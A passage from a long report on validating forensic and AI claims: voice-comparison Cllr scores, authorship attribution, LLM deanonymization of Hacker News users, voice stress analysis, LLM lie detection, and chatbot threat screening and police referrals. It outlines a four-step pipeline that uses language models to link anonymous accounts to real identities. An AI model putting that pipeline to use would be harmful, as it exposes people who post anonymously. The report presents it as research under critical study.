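| Nuance 11.1 | 0.255 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 3.1% |
| Phonexia BETA4 | 0.208 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 2.2% |

All ten systems had a Cllr well below 1, and those using newer technology generally did better than those using older technology. Systems also did better when their users had tuned them with recordings from the conditions of the case. Nuance 9.2 confused speakers less often than VOCALISE 2017B but had a slightly worse Cllr, because its likelihood ratios were less well calibrated. With only 61 speakers, that gap may be due to chance. Even so, an error rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a system whose ratios will go to a court, because it doesn't measure calibration.

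Michael Jessen of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office was among those who tested the Nuance products. The BAMF, another German federal agency, runs DIAS on Nuance software but has published nothing comparable about DIAS.

Morrison and Enzinger warn that the results come from a single case and may not hold for others. Weber and colleagues' work supports this, showing that the same software can perform several times better or worse depending on the recording. Their system equalled the best score on the common test, 0.208. They then prepared it for a case involving women's calls to call centres and tested it on simulated calls of different lengths. For one type of call, its Cllr was 0.374 with five seconds of the unknown speaker's speech, 0.150 with 30 seconds and 0.095 with 90 seconds. With men's voices and 45 seconds of speech, about as much as in the common test, it scored between 0.057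 and 0.118, better than on the common test, probably because the sound was cleaner.

### Could a judge just listen?

At a Canadian appeal hearing in 2018, a lawyer asked Morrison, an expert witness, why the judge could not simply listen to the recordings and decide. Basu and colleagues, who include Morrison, later tested this approach by playing 61 pairs of roughly 15-second clips from the common case to 169 people with university degrees and asking them for likelihood ratios.

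On these shorter clips, the automatic system scored 0.42 and the best listener scored 0.51, where lower is better. Of the 169 listeners, 104 scored 1 or worse, so their ratios would not have helped a court. The listeners were paid online volunteers, and some may not have tried very hard, but even the most capable did worse than the system. Like them, a judge would have no special training. The researchers were also testing a system that several of them had helped develop.

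Two of the listeners show how overconfidence raises Cllr. One almost always gave a likelihood ratio of 100 and had a Cllr of 2.29. Another always gave a ratio of 2 and had a Cllr of 0.93. These scores imply that both favoured the right hypothesis about 65% of the time, which justifies a ratio of about 2 but not 100.

These results are compatible with the near-perfect scores of Hoskin's Syrian listeners, who were recognising an accent they had heard all their lives. Basu's listeners were matching the voices of strangers, and skill at one of these tasks is little evidence of skill at the other.

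### The 2021 consensus

Twelve specialists met in September 2019 to agree on when a voice-comparison system is good enough for court. The statement that followed has 13 authors and seven further supporters, among them police scientists, statisticians and a public prosecutor's office employee. Its recommendations for practitioners include the following:

- Tell the court which hypotheses, population and recording conditions the test assumed.
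- Judge whether the test recordings are close enough to the case, and explain that judgement to the court. If no suitable data exist, stop.
- Report the Cllr and a Tippett plot, a graph of every ratio the system produced in the test. If they show poor calibration, stop.
- Check the ratio in the case against the test. If the test produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100, a ratio of 10,000 in the case is suspicious and probably a mistake.

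The specialists set the pass mark for Cllr at 1, which looks very lenient. They reason that several weak pieces of evidence pointing the same way can add up to a strong case. That is sound as long as the court receives the likelihood ratio itself and treats a ratio of 2 as weak evidence. The pass mark would not protect anyone in a procedure like the BAMF's, where an official looks at a set of probabilities and ticks one of two boxes. A Cllr slightly below 1 on a small test set could also be due to chance.

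The statement covers only systems that calculate numerical ratios from measurements. Many practitioners instead analyse voices by ear, with some acoustic measurement. Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison by a human expert?*, propose validating this approach mainly through competency tests of the expert. Morrison objected, and in their reply, *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), they accuse Morrison of allowing only one way to demonstrate validity, a position they think contradicts both the consensus and common sense.

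They have some evidence that experts can do well. Basu and colleagues cite two earlier tests, in which such practitioners made as few errors as an automatic system in one and fewer in the other. The dispute may also be narrower than it sounds, because Basu's experiment shows that Cllr can be used to score people as easily as software. An expert who states likelihood ratios for enough realistic pairs could therefore meet the same standard, though a competency test with a handful of easy pairs would not be enough.

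### Who wrote this?

The equivalent task for written text is authorship verification, deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. PAN, a series of shared tasks, has given competing teams the same pairs of texts to judge. In 2021 it used English fan fiction. In 2022 and 2023 it made the task harder by pairing different kinds of text, and some pairs in 2023 matched speech with writing. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, note that studies have consistently found that performance drops substantially when the kind of text changes.

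One reason to expect this is that people write differently in a review than in a story, so their habits may not carry over. Another is that a program can do well on an easy test by matching topics. If both texts by one author are about dragons and most other texts are not, the program can match them by the word "dragon".

Kiefer and colleagues collected 21 years of stories, reviews and forum posts from a German fan-fiction site. They took same-author pairs from different stories or discussions to make it harder to match texts by topic. An author may still write about the same fictional world twice, so topic probably still helps match some pairs. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and guessing would give about 0.5.

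The best model, a version of Google's Gemma 4 trained for the task, scored 0.89 on pairs of reviews. Training it on stories or forum posts instead lowered its score on reviews by about 0.2. The best result on pairs that combined a review with a forum post was 0.77, from a model trained on a mixture of all the kinds of text, so varied training data helps a good deal.

A long gap between texts lowered the score just as much, from 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart to 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. An investigator who compares an anonymous letter with a suspect's old school essays would face both problems. Kiefer and colleagues found no sign that texts written after the release of ChatGPT were harder to judge, but they didn't know which writers had used AI.

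### From two texts to thousands

Finding a text's author among many candidates is much harder than judging whether two texts share an author. The US intelligence research agency IARPA has funded work on finding authors across genres, including *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (2025). *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the two tasks. It tested 47 neural models, without special training for the task, on texts in ten languages.

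The best model at judging pairs of texts had an equal error rate of 7.6%. But when it searched 21,808 candidate texts, it placed one by the right author among its top five for only 24.7% of queries. The best model at searching did so for 25.8%.

These results are compatible because a 7.6% false match rate across 21,808 candidates means that about 1,650 wrong texts match each query, and the right one has to outrank nearly all of them. The pairs also seem to include texts in different languages, which are easy to reject, so the error rate within one language is probably higher.

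Even a tiny false-match rate becomes a problem in a large pool of candidates. Suppose a system wrongly matches one candidate in 10,000, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match is about 1% with 100 candidates, 10% with 1,000, 63% with 10,000 and over 99.9% with 89,000.

If one of 89,000 people wrote a text and nothing else is known, the prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 88,999. The odds rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 therefore raises the probability to only about 10%, though it would be impressive in a case with one suspect.

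### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Language models have made such searches much more effective. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. They knew the right answers because these users had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then ran a search in four steps:

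1. A language model summarised what each user's posts revealed, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. The system turned the summaries into lists of numbers and found the 100 forum users most similar to each LinkedIn profile.
3. A language model chose the likeliest of the 100, or none.
4. A stronger model checked that choice and stated its confidence. The system gave an answer only if the confidence was above a threshold.

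Recall is the share of people with a match whom the system correctly identifies, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. A higher threshold for giving an answer raises precision and lowers recall.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, using structured data | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

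Recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with a pool of 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. This surprisingly small drop suggests that many of these people had revealed a combination of facts that almost nobody else shared. The researchers extrapolate to about 45% for a million candidates, though they tested no pool near that size.

People who reveal less are much harder to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and smaller ones, then tried to match the two parts using only the films each person had discussed. Recall at 90% precision was 8.5% overall, 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

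They also gave an AI agent with web search the anonymised profiles of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost one to four dollars.

These methods rely mainly on what people say about themselves, and much less on style. Someone could therefore mislead them by planting false details, just as a sentence about espresso misled the models used to identify a writer's first language.

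### How far the precision figures carry

Users who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so recall would probably be lower for people who are. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other users. Even so, it doesn't follow that an answer is likely to be right whatever the setting, as they conclude, because precision also depends on the number of correct answers. Out of 100 people, a system with 54% recall and 90% precision identifies 54 correctly and 6 wrongly. If more careful users cut the correct answers to 10 and the 6 wrong ones remain, precision falls to about 63%.

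The main test also guaranteed that everyone had a match in the pool. In a real search, the person may have no account on the other site at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

Here π is the share of people who have a match, and TPR is recall. FMR is the share of people with a match for whom the system names the wrong person, and FPIR is the share of people without a match for whom it names anyone. As in asylum testing, precision depends on the base rate. With invented rates of 50% for TPR, 4% for FMR and 2% for FPIR, precision is 93% if everyone has a match, 69% if one person in ten does, and 20% if one in 100 does.

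The researchers estimate that, in a test on Reddit users, their method would reach 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The test was too small to support that estimate. At that base rate, 90% precision requires the system to give a false answer for no more than about one in a million people without a match, and the test included only about 5,000 such people. The system must have given no false answers at the strictest threshold, since even one would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4%. But a system with a true false-answer rate as high as one in 1,700 could also make no errors in 5,000 cases, and its precision would be below 2%.

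The published precision figures therefore don't justify an employer or a court in treating a name from such a system as established.

### What carries over to origin

Agencies could adopt much of the voice-comparison procedure for origin analysis. Before the test, an analyst or a program would need two hypotheses, such as that the speaker grew up in Daraa or in northern Jordan. The relevant population would be speakers from the places where someone falsely claiming to be from Daraa might really have grown up. Choosing the alternative hypothesis this way is better than always using Cairo or Iraq.

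The consensus rule to stop when there are no suitable data would also have helped. DIAS had no model for Yemeni Arabic, so under that rule nobody should have used it to assess a Yemeni's claim. Cllr would also work for any origin system that gives likelihood ratios, including Uluslu, Gales and colleagues' method for identifying a writer's first language. Human analysts could state ratios in tests, as Basu's listeners did, even if their reports to officials still used words.

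Pool size also matters when testing claims to infer origin. Checking a claimed origin against one alternative is easier than naming an origin from 20 countries, much as judging whether two samples share a speaker or author is easier than searching a pool of candidates. A good score on the easier task doesn't show that a system can do the harder one.

Ground truth is easier to establish for a speaker's identity than for a speaker's origin. Researchers can be certain that two recordings come from the same person if they record that person twice. They can also reuse speakers across pairs, which is how 61 men produced 9,720 different-speaker pairs. Those pairs are not 9,720 independent tests, since one man with an unusual voice affects hundreds of them. In tests of origin, each speaker usually provides only one life history, and researchers have to establish it from documents or trust the speaker's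 account.

A speaker can also have more than one correct origin. The hypotheses compared in a likelihood ratio must be mutually exclusive, but "grew up in Syria" and "grew up in Egypt" can both be true of a boy who moved from one to the other at 13. Comparing whole life histories would avoid this problem, but for most histories nobody has collected the recordings needed for a test.

Near a dialect border, a small error about language can put a speaker in the wrong country. A system that places a Daraa speaker a few kilometres too far south, for example, names Jordan instead of Syria. Cllr would also count this as wrong, because it treats each hypothesis as either true or false. Testers could report separate scores for speakers from near the border and from far away, so that an official assessing a claim from Daraa doesn't rely on a score based mostly on speakers from Damascus.

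## Tests of claims to detect intent or deception

Intent is the hardest hidden attribute to test. Unlike a speaker's identity, it can change within a day. A man who threatens a colleague in anger may not mean it, or may mean it and then give up the idea. Testers can rarely find out which, because only he knew at the time, and people with harmful plans have good reason to lie about them.

Claims to detect intent also come in several kinds, which need different evidence:

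- A stated plan is something a person has said they will do. Testers can check whether software finds such statements by reading the same text, but this doesn't tell them whether the person meant it.
- A predicted act hasn't happened yet. The correct answer lies in the future and may depend on what other people do in the meantime.
- A concealed purpose is one that the person hides or denies, so detecting it usually means detecting a lie.

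Software could find every written threat and still fail to predict which writers will act. Most research is about lies, mainly lies about facts or opinions, because researchers can sometimes check those.

### Voice stress analysis

Voice stress analysis software measures changes in the voice and reports whether a speaker seems deceptive. Most manufacturers say it detects tiny tremors caused by the stress of hiding something. This requires inferring stress from the voice, and then lying from the stress. The second inference looks especially weak, since an honest person in a police station may be terrified and a practised liar may be calm.

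In a laboratory, researchers know who is lying because they tell people to lie. Some laboratory studies have found that speech changes under stress, but the lies were minor and the volunteers faced no consequences if caught. Defenders of the software could dismiss poor results by saying that without real danger there was no stress to detect. Researchers can't threaten volunteers with prison, but they can raise the stakes a little, for example by having people argue against their own strong beliefs while they think their peers are watching.

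The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) describes a field study that met this objection. Researchers interviewed 319 men who had been in an Oklahoma jail for less than 24 hours. They asked whether the men had used marijuana in the past 30 days or any of four other drugs in the past 72 hours, then compared the answers with urine tests. They used two programs, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA) and the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), in separate periods. Both companies had approved the questions, and their certified examiners interpreted the results alongside the research team.

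| Program | Lies caught | False alarms among truthful answers | Likelihood ratio of a "deceptive" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVA | 21% | 5% | 4.2 |
| CVSA | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Average reported for both | 15% | 8.5% | 1.8 |

CVSA flagged truthful answers as deceptive slightly more often than it flagged lies. LVA looks better, but its advantage could be due to chance, because only about 45 of the 319 men lied and they were split between the two programs.

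The researchers put overall accuracy at about 50%, no better than chance, when lies and truths were weighted equally. If each man had given one answer, the programs would have been right about 81% of the time, because most of the men were truthful. But an interviewer would have been right 86% of the time by believing everyone. About 78% of the men whom the programs called deceptive would also have been telling the truth.

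The software may still have made people more honest. The researchers told the men that a computer would detect deceptive answers, and only 14% lied, compared with 40% in an earlier survey at the same jail without the software. Both groups knew that they would be asked for a urine sample. The comparison was not controlled, because the earlier survey was longer and involved different men. Even if the effect is real, a fake device might have worked just as well, so the effect is not evidence that the software can detect lies. The National Institute of Justice also mentions reports of false confessions in investigations that used such software.

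*Charlatanry in forensic speech science* (Eriksson and Lacerda, 2007) had already attacked LVA on different grounds. The two Swedish academics studied its published patent and found no evidence that the method might work, as Lacerda later explained in *A critical phonetic perspective on truth verification by advanced voice analysis technology*. Lacerda thought that LVA probably performed "a rather crude and arbitrary voice analysis". A set of slides about the 2007 article describes LVA as 500 lines of code that compute statistics on meaningless by-products of digitising the sound, and lists insurers, banks and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions among the users.

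Amir Liberman and the manufacturer, Nemesysco, complained to the journal's publisher that the article was highly defamatory and contained many inaccuracies, and that nobody had given them a chance to comment. According to the slides, the journal then retracted it. Neuroskeptic (2009) reports in *Nemesysco Strike Back, in Press Release Form* that the company threatened legal action and later issued a press release in its defence.

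Nemesysco had a reasonable complaint about not being consulted, but neither that complaint nor the retraction is evidence that LVA works. A patent can't show how well a product performs either. The jail study measured performance and gives LVA little support. Police interest has nevertheless continued, as Walker describes for CVSA in *A Guilty Voice*.

### Language models as lie detectors

People are poor at detecting lies, so software has a low standard to beat. Bond and DePaulo's much-cited 2006 review put average human accuracy at about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, note that professionals do poorly too. This is another reason to distrust remarks such as the one Sprakab's analysts made when they wrote that an asylum seeker's account sounded rehearsed.

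General-purpose language models have done about as badly. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 700 statements, half of them lies. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6% of the time and labelled 58.3% of the statements truthful. These figures imply that they correctly labelled about 63% of the truths and 46% of the lies. A lie was therefore only about 1.25 times as likely as a truth to be labelled a lie.

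The prompts drew on seven theories of deception. In half of the judgements, the models also received relevant passages from the theory's main publications, which made no difference to accuracy. But the choice of theory strongly affected how often the models classified statements as truthful. They did so for 88% of statements when prompted with truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest, but only 32% with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that others could check. Average accuracy was between 51% and 59% for all seven theories.

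Results also varied widely with the material. On one set of cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. Someone who tried all seven and published only the best result could make a weak method look useful.

According to Markowitz and Levine's summary of an earlier study, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), language models were nearly 80% accurate on statements from real trials but only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. In trial data, however, researchers typically infer who lied from the court's decision, which may be wrong.

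Programs trained specifically to detect lies do better. Loconte and colleagues combined results for 3,653 models on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. If such a program were equally good with lies and truths, it would be about 2.9 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true (a likelihood ratio of 2.9). If one statement in ten were a lie, about three-quarters of the statements it called lies would be true.

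Even 74% may be too optimistic for practical use, because much of the test data was unsuitable:

- Only 36 of the 289 reports reviewed (12%) used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. Another 110 told people to lie or be truthful but couldn't check what they then said.
- In 75 reports, researchers inferred who was lying, sometimes from people's impressions. A program trained on such labels may learn to imitate human judges who are themselves little better than chance.
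- A quarter of the reports used collections of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A program could score well by recognising the source.

The programs also accounted poorly for how rare lies may be. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% that a program would have scored by always choosing the more common answer.

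Researchers had tested only 24% of the models on a separate dataset. Accuracy on the separate datasets was a modest 4.7 percentage points lower on average, but some models did no better than chance when the subject changed. Loconte and colleagues give the example of a model that detected deceptive opinions but failed on deceptive intentions. A program trained on fake reviews would probably have the same problem detecting planned crimes.

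The team suspects that lie detection from words has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, partly because careful manual methods reach about 70%. This is possible, since a liar and an honest person may use very similar words, but faults shared by the datasets could also hold scores down. The team searched for studies in March 2025, and only 12 of the reports in its main comparison tested large language models, mostly without special training. Those models did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical methods, but this doesn't show what the best models of late 2026 could do.

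Sound and video have improved deception detection less than one might expect. *DecepGPT* (2026) lists earlier specialised systems that scored between 53% and 68% on three collections of recordings. Its own system beat GPT-4o, used without special training, by six or seven percentage points on each. In an earlier study of recordings, Markowitz and Levine found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to classify people as honest when they talked about their friends and as lying when they were questioned about cheating. It may have been responding to the situation more than to signs of lying, and an asylum interview could also lead it to classify people as lying.

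### Screening chatbot conversations

AI companies now look for signs of planned violence in what people tell chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company screens ChatGPT conversations in several stages:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag a conversation or account.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material in context, including earlier conversations where relevant. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.
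3. For a small number of serious cases, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have named a target, means or time.

OpenAI treats self-harm differently. It directs users to crisis services, and in September 2025 it said it didn't refer such cases to the police because of privacy concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

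OpenAI has published little about how well the screening works. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but didn't say which countries they concerned, how many led to arrests or how many users it had screened (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including error rates. It does publish the number of reports it makes about child exploitation, which its *Trust & transparency* page puts at 126,597 for the first half of 2026.

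The available test results measure how ChatGPT replies, not whom OpenAI reports. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI says an update improved safe responses by 52% in simulated cases of harm to others that developed over several conversations, and by 39% for self-harm. The figures don't include the starting rates. If 52% is a relative gain, the rate of safe responses could have risen from 10% to about 15% or from 60% to about 91%. OpenAI also says that ordinary conversations stayed about as good as before, which is reassuring but is not a false alarm rate.

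### Why rare threats produce many false alarms

Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning real violence, and a program flags 99% of these people and 1% of everyone else. Among ten million users, 100 would be planning violence, and the program would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 99,999 of the other 9,999,900 users, so it would flag about 1,000 people for each person planning violence.

Suppose one person in 100,000 has the intent a program is meant to detect, and the program correctly classifies 99% of people with that intent and 99% of people without it. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 99, but the prior odds are 1 to 99,999, so only about 1 in 1,000 flagged people would have the intent. The program would be 99% accurate. A program that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate, but useless because it would detect no one.

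The 1% in this example applies to users. If it applied to each conversation instead, the program would wrongly flag many more people, especially those who chat often.

Statements about suicide are much more common. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With the same error rates, a program that detects such conversations would wrongly flag about seven people for each one it flagged correctly. That may be acceptable if the program only gives them a hotline number. But even a correct flag would identify only what someone had written, and many of these people will never attempt suicide.

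### What human review can add

Defenders of screening can fairly reply that a flag only starts a human review, so police would not go to the homes of all 1,000 innocent people flagged for each real threat. OpenAI says reviewers are needed because automated systems may not fully capture "intent or nuance". The table continues the example with two reviews, each of which forwards 90% of the real threats and 1% of the harmless cases it receives.

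| Stage | Real threats left | Harmless people left | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by software | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by first review | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Passed on by second review | 80 | 10 | 89% |

So a series of checks can turn very weak evidence into a fairly strong case, though it misses 20 of the 100 real threats. But the calculation assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both read the same chat and the first mistakes a crime novelist's notes for a real threat, the second may also do so. Loconte and colleagues also cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate lie-detection program less accurate. A review is most useful when it brings in new evidence, such as whether the intended victim exists, but the company may be unable to check that without contacting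 the police.

The first review also needs many people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At the rates in the example, the software would flag about eight million of them, and reviewing each for one minute within a week would take more than 3,000 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

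OpenAI's actual procedure must be far more selective than this, since 200 referrals in three months is about one for every four million weekly users. That limits how many people it can wrongly report to the police, but it may also cause OpenAI to miss many real threats. If one user in 100,000 were dangerous, there would be 8,000 such people, and 200 referrals would cover only 2.5% of them even if every referral were correct. The true rate is unknown, so these figures can't show how many threats OpenAI misses.

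Some consequences may also take effect without human review. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings. Losing a chat is much less harmful than a police visit, but the defence that a person checks every flag may not apply here.

### Known misses and doubtful alarms

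The best-known missed case is the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reports a *Mother Jones* investigation that found the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. OpenAI had banned an account in June, before the attack, but hadn't told the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for this, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. The company had evidently noticed something wrong with the account, so the failure was in deciding what to do about it, which better detection software alone would not have fixed. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users and others, including 30 new cases over Tumbler Ridge.

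A lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, describes a similar gap between detection and action. His parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that no human moderator stepped in. The complaint also cites OpenAI's claim that its moderation technology detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. OpenAI has replied that the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats that need more context. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and didn't search conversations for signs of self-harm.

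Lawsuits and news reports bring missed cases to light because someone has died. False alarms are harder to find, since a person wrongly flagged may never learn of it, and one wrongly reported to the police may prefer to keep quiet. One disputed case concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo notes that OpenAI linked to a report of this case to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plans.

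### How intervention hides the outcome

A successful intervention also removes the evidence that would show it was needed. If the police stop someone, no attack happens, whether that person was going to attack or was only fantasising. Similarly, a person who decided against self-harm after seeing a hotline number may look just like one who was never in danger.

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI informed the FBI, and local police arrested him. He later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean news report, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). The stated plan is well documented, and reporting it was surely reasonable. But the plea can't prove that he would have carried out the plan, so counting every conviction as a prevented murder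 would overstate how well the screening works.

Criminal charges are even weaker evidence. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another Florida case, in which a woman faces a felony charge after telling the chatbot Claude about violent ideas. Prosecutors may base such a charge on the same conversation that led to the report. If so, the charge doesn't independently confirm that she meant to act.

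No responsible company would leave credible threats unreported just to learn how many people carry them out. Police can instead look for preparations outside the chat, such as buying a weapon or following the intended victim. This evidence was mixed in the case of the financial analyst. He had reportedly noted where his former girlfriend spent her time. He also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none.

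## How a capability claim should be tested and reported

A claim about dialect is much easier to test than a claim about intent, because testers can find people whose upbringing is on record. A company might say its model identifies a speaker's Arabic dialect region from two minutes of telephone speech, which is roughly what DIAS is meant to do. An agency considering buying the model would have to decide which speakers to test it on, how many to test, and what information officials should see with each result.

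### Making the claim precise

PCAST, a council of scientists who advise the US president, argued in a 2016 report on forensic science that a method can be imperfect as long as someone has measured its accuracy and found it high enough for the intended use. In this example, an official will use the result only to decide whether to order a full expert analysis. The company should state this use in writing, along with the uses it rules out, such as refusing an application.

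"Dialect region" needs a definition too, because researchers divide up Arabic inconsistently, as *Arab Voices* (2026) notes. The company should list its regions and the places in each. If Yemen and Sudan are in none of them, the model needs a "none of these" answer, and the test should include Yemenis and Sudanese to check whether the model gives it.

In a real case, the question is narrower, such as whether a woman grew up in Homs, in Syria, as she says, or in Egypt, as an official suspects. In its guidance *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator asks experts in England and Wales to assess their findings under pairs of mutually exclusive propositions like these. If nobody has offered an alternative, the expert may supply one but should say so. The Regulator warns that an alternative that merely denies the first proposition can inflate the likelihood ratio.

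That would happen here if the alternative were "anywhere outside Syria". Most Arabic speakers outside Syria sound very different from Syrians, so a Levantine result would look like strong support for the woman's claim, even though it would do almost nothing to rule out Jordan.

### Choosing the speakers

PCAST wants test samples to come from the same populations as real cases and match real evidence in quality. For this claim, that means recording people from Syria and Egypt for two minutes each, in an ordinary office, on the kind of telephone officials will use.

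Existing recordings are unlikely to be good enough. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026), a study of Saudi and Gulf speech recognition, found no usefully large public collection of real Saudi call-centre speech sampled at 8 kHz, the low rate used for telephone audio. The researchers combined private calls, which they could not release, with public recordings, some of which they converted to telephone quality. Conversion can imitate the sound of a phone line, but it doesn't add office noise or make a speaker sound nervous, so the agency would probably have to make its own recordings.

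The testers must also know where each speaker grew up from something other than the speech. School records can show this, but a passport or an expert who has listened to the recording can't. Old cases are useful only if it was later established where the speaker grew up. PCAST describes a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified that the error rate was one in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications and knew of one mistake. The witness had assumed that every mistake had been discovered.

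The test should include speakers with complicated histories, with separate scores for people from Daraa and northern Jordan, people who moved between Syria and Egypt as children, and Kurds who speak Arabic as a second language.

The test also needs people who disguise their speech. If the woman's claim is false, she is an Egyptian trying to sound Syrian, and will probably sound less Egyptian than someone speaking naturally. The testers could give Egyptian volunteers a few weeks to practise and pay a bonus to those whom the model accepts as Syrian. Sullivan and colleagues also ran a contest in generating dialect speech from text for ten Arab countries, and such software may soon make disguise easier. This matters little while applicants have to speak in an office, but it would be a serious problem if they could call from home.

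### How many speakers are enough

A test on a limited number of people gives only an estimate of the true accuracy. Statisticians therefore report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. For *n* speakers and a share *p* of correct answers, one good formula, the Wilson score interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

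where *z* is 1.96. Each of these results is 85% correct:

| Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| 85 of 100 | 77% to 91% |
| 850 of 1,000 | 83% to 87% |

A company that tests its model on 100 people, 20 from each of five regions, can usefully estimate the model's average accuracy but can say very little about its accuracy for any one region. If the model is correct for 17 of 20 Iraqis, its true error rate for Iraqis might be as low as one in 20 or higher than one in three.

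A perfect score on a small test can mislead too. PCAST recommends telling juries the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a test's results. If the model makes no errors on *n* speakers, this is the rate *e* at which (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is 3% for 100 speakers and 26% for ten.

The agency can use the same reasoning to decide how many people to recruit for each group. To be 95% sure that the model misclassifies fewer than 5% of truthful Syrians, it needs 59 speakers if the model makes no errors, 93 if the model makes one and 153 if it makes three. Each person counts once, because ten recordings of one man mostly show how the model performs on him.

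These calculations allow only for chance. If all 153 Syrians are students from Damascus, the interval describes students from Damascus.

### Running the test

None of the test speakers may appear in the model's training data, and their recordings should come from a different source than the training recordings. PCAST adds that neither the examiner nor anyone in contact with the examiner should know the right answers, and that the testers should choose their method of analysis beforehand and have no stake in the outcome. For a model, this means the company hands over one frozen version, with its threshold for giving an answer already set. Neither the company nor the staff who make the recordings should see the list of correct origins.

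PCAST also wants other scientists to be able to access the data and software, and it wants several groups to repeat the study. Publishing refugees' voices could endanger them, but the testers could publish anonymized results for each speaker and let outside researchers work with the recordings on a secure computer.

Some prosecutors think such tests make experts look worse than they are. Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, objects that PCAST relied on studies that left out the second check laboratories normally make, and that a study's results describe the examiners who took part, not the discipline. The first objection is fair, and testing the whole procedure, including the check, would address it. The second is weaker for software, because every office can run the same version.

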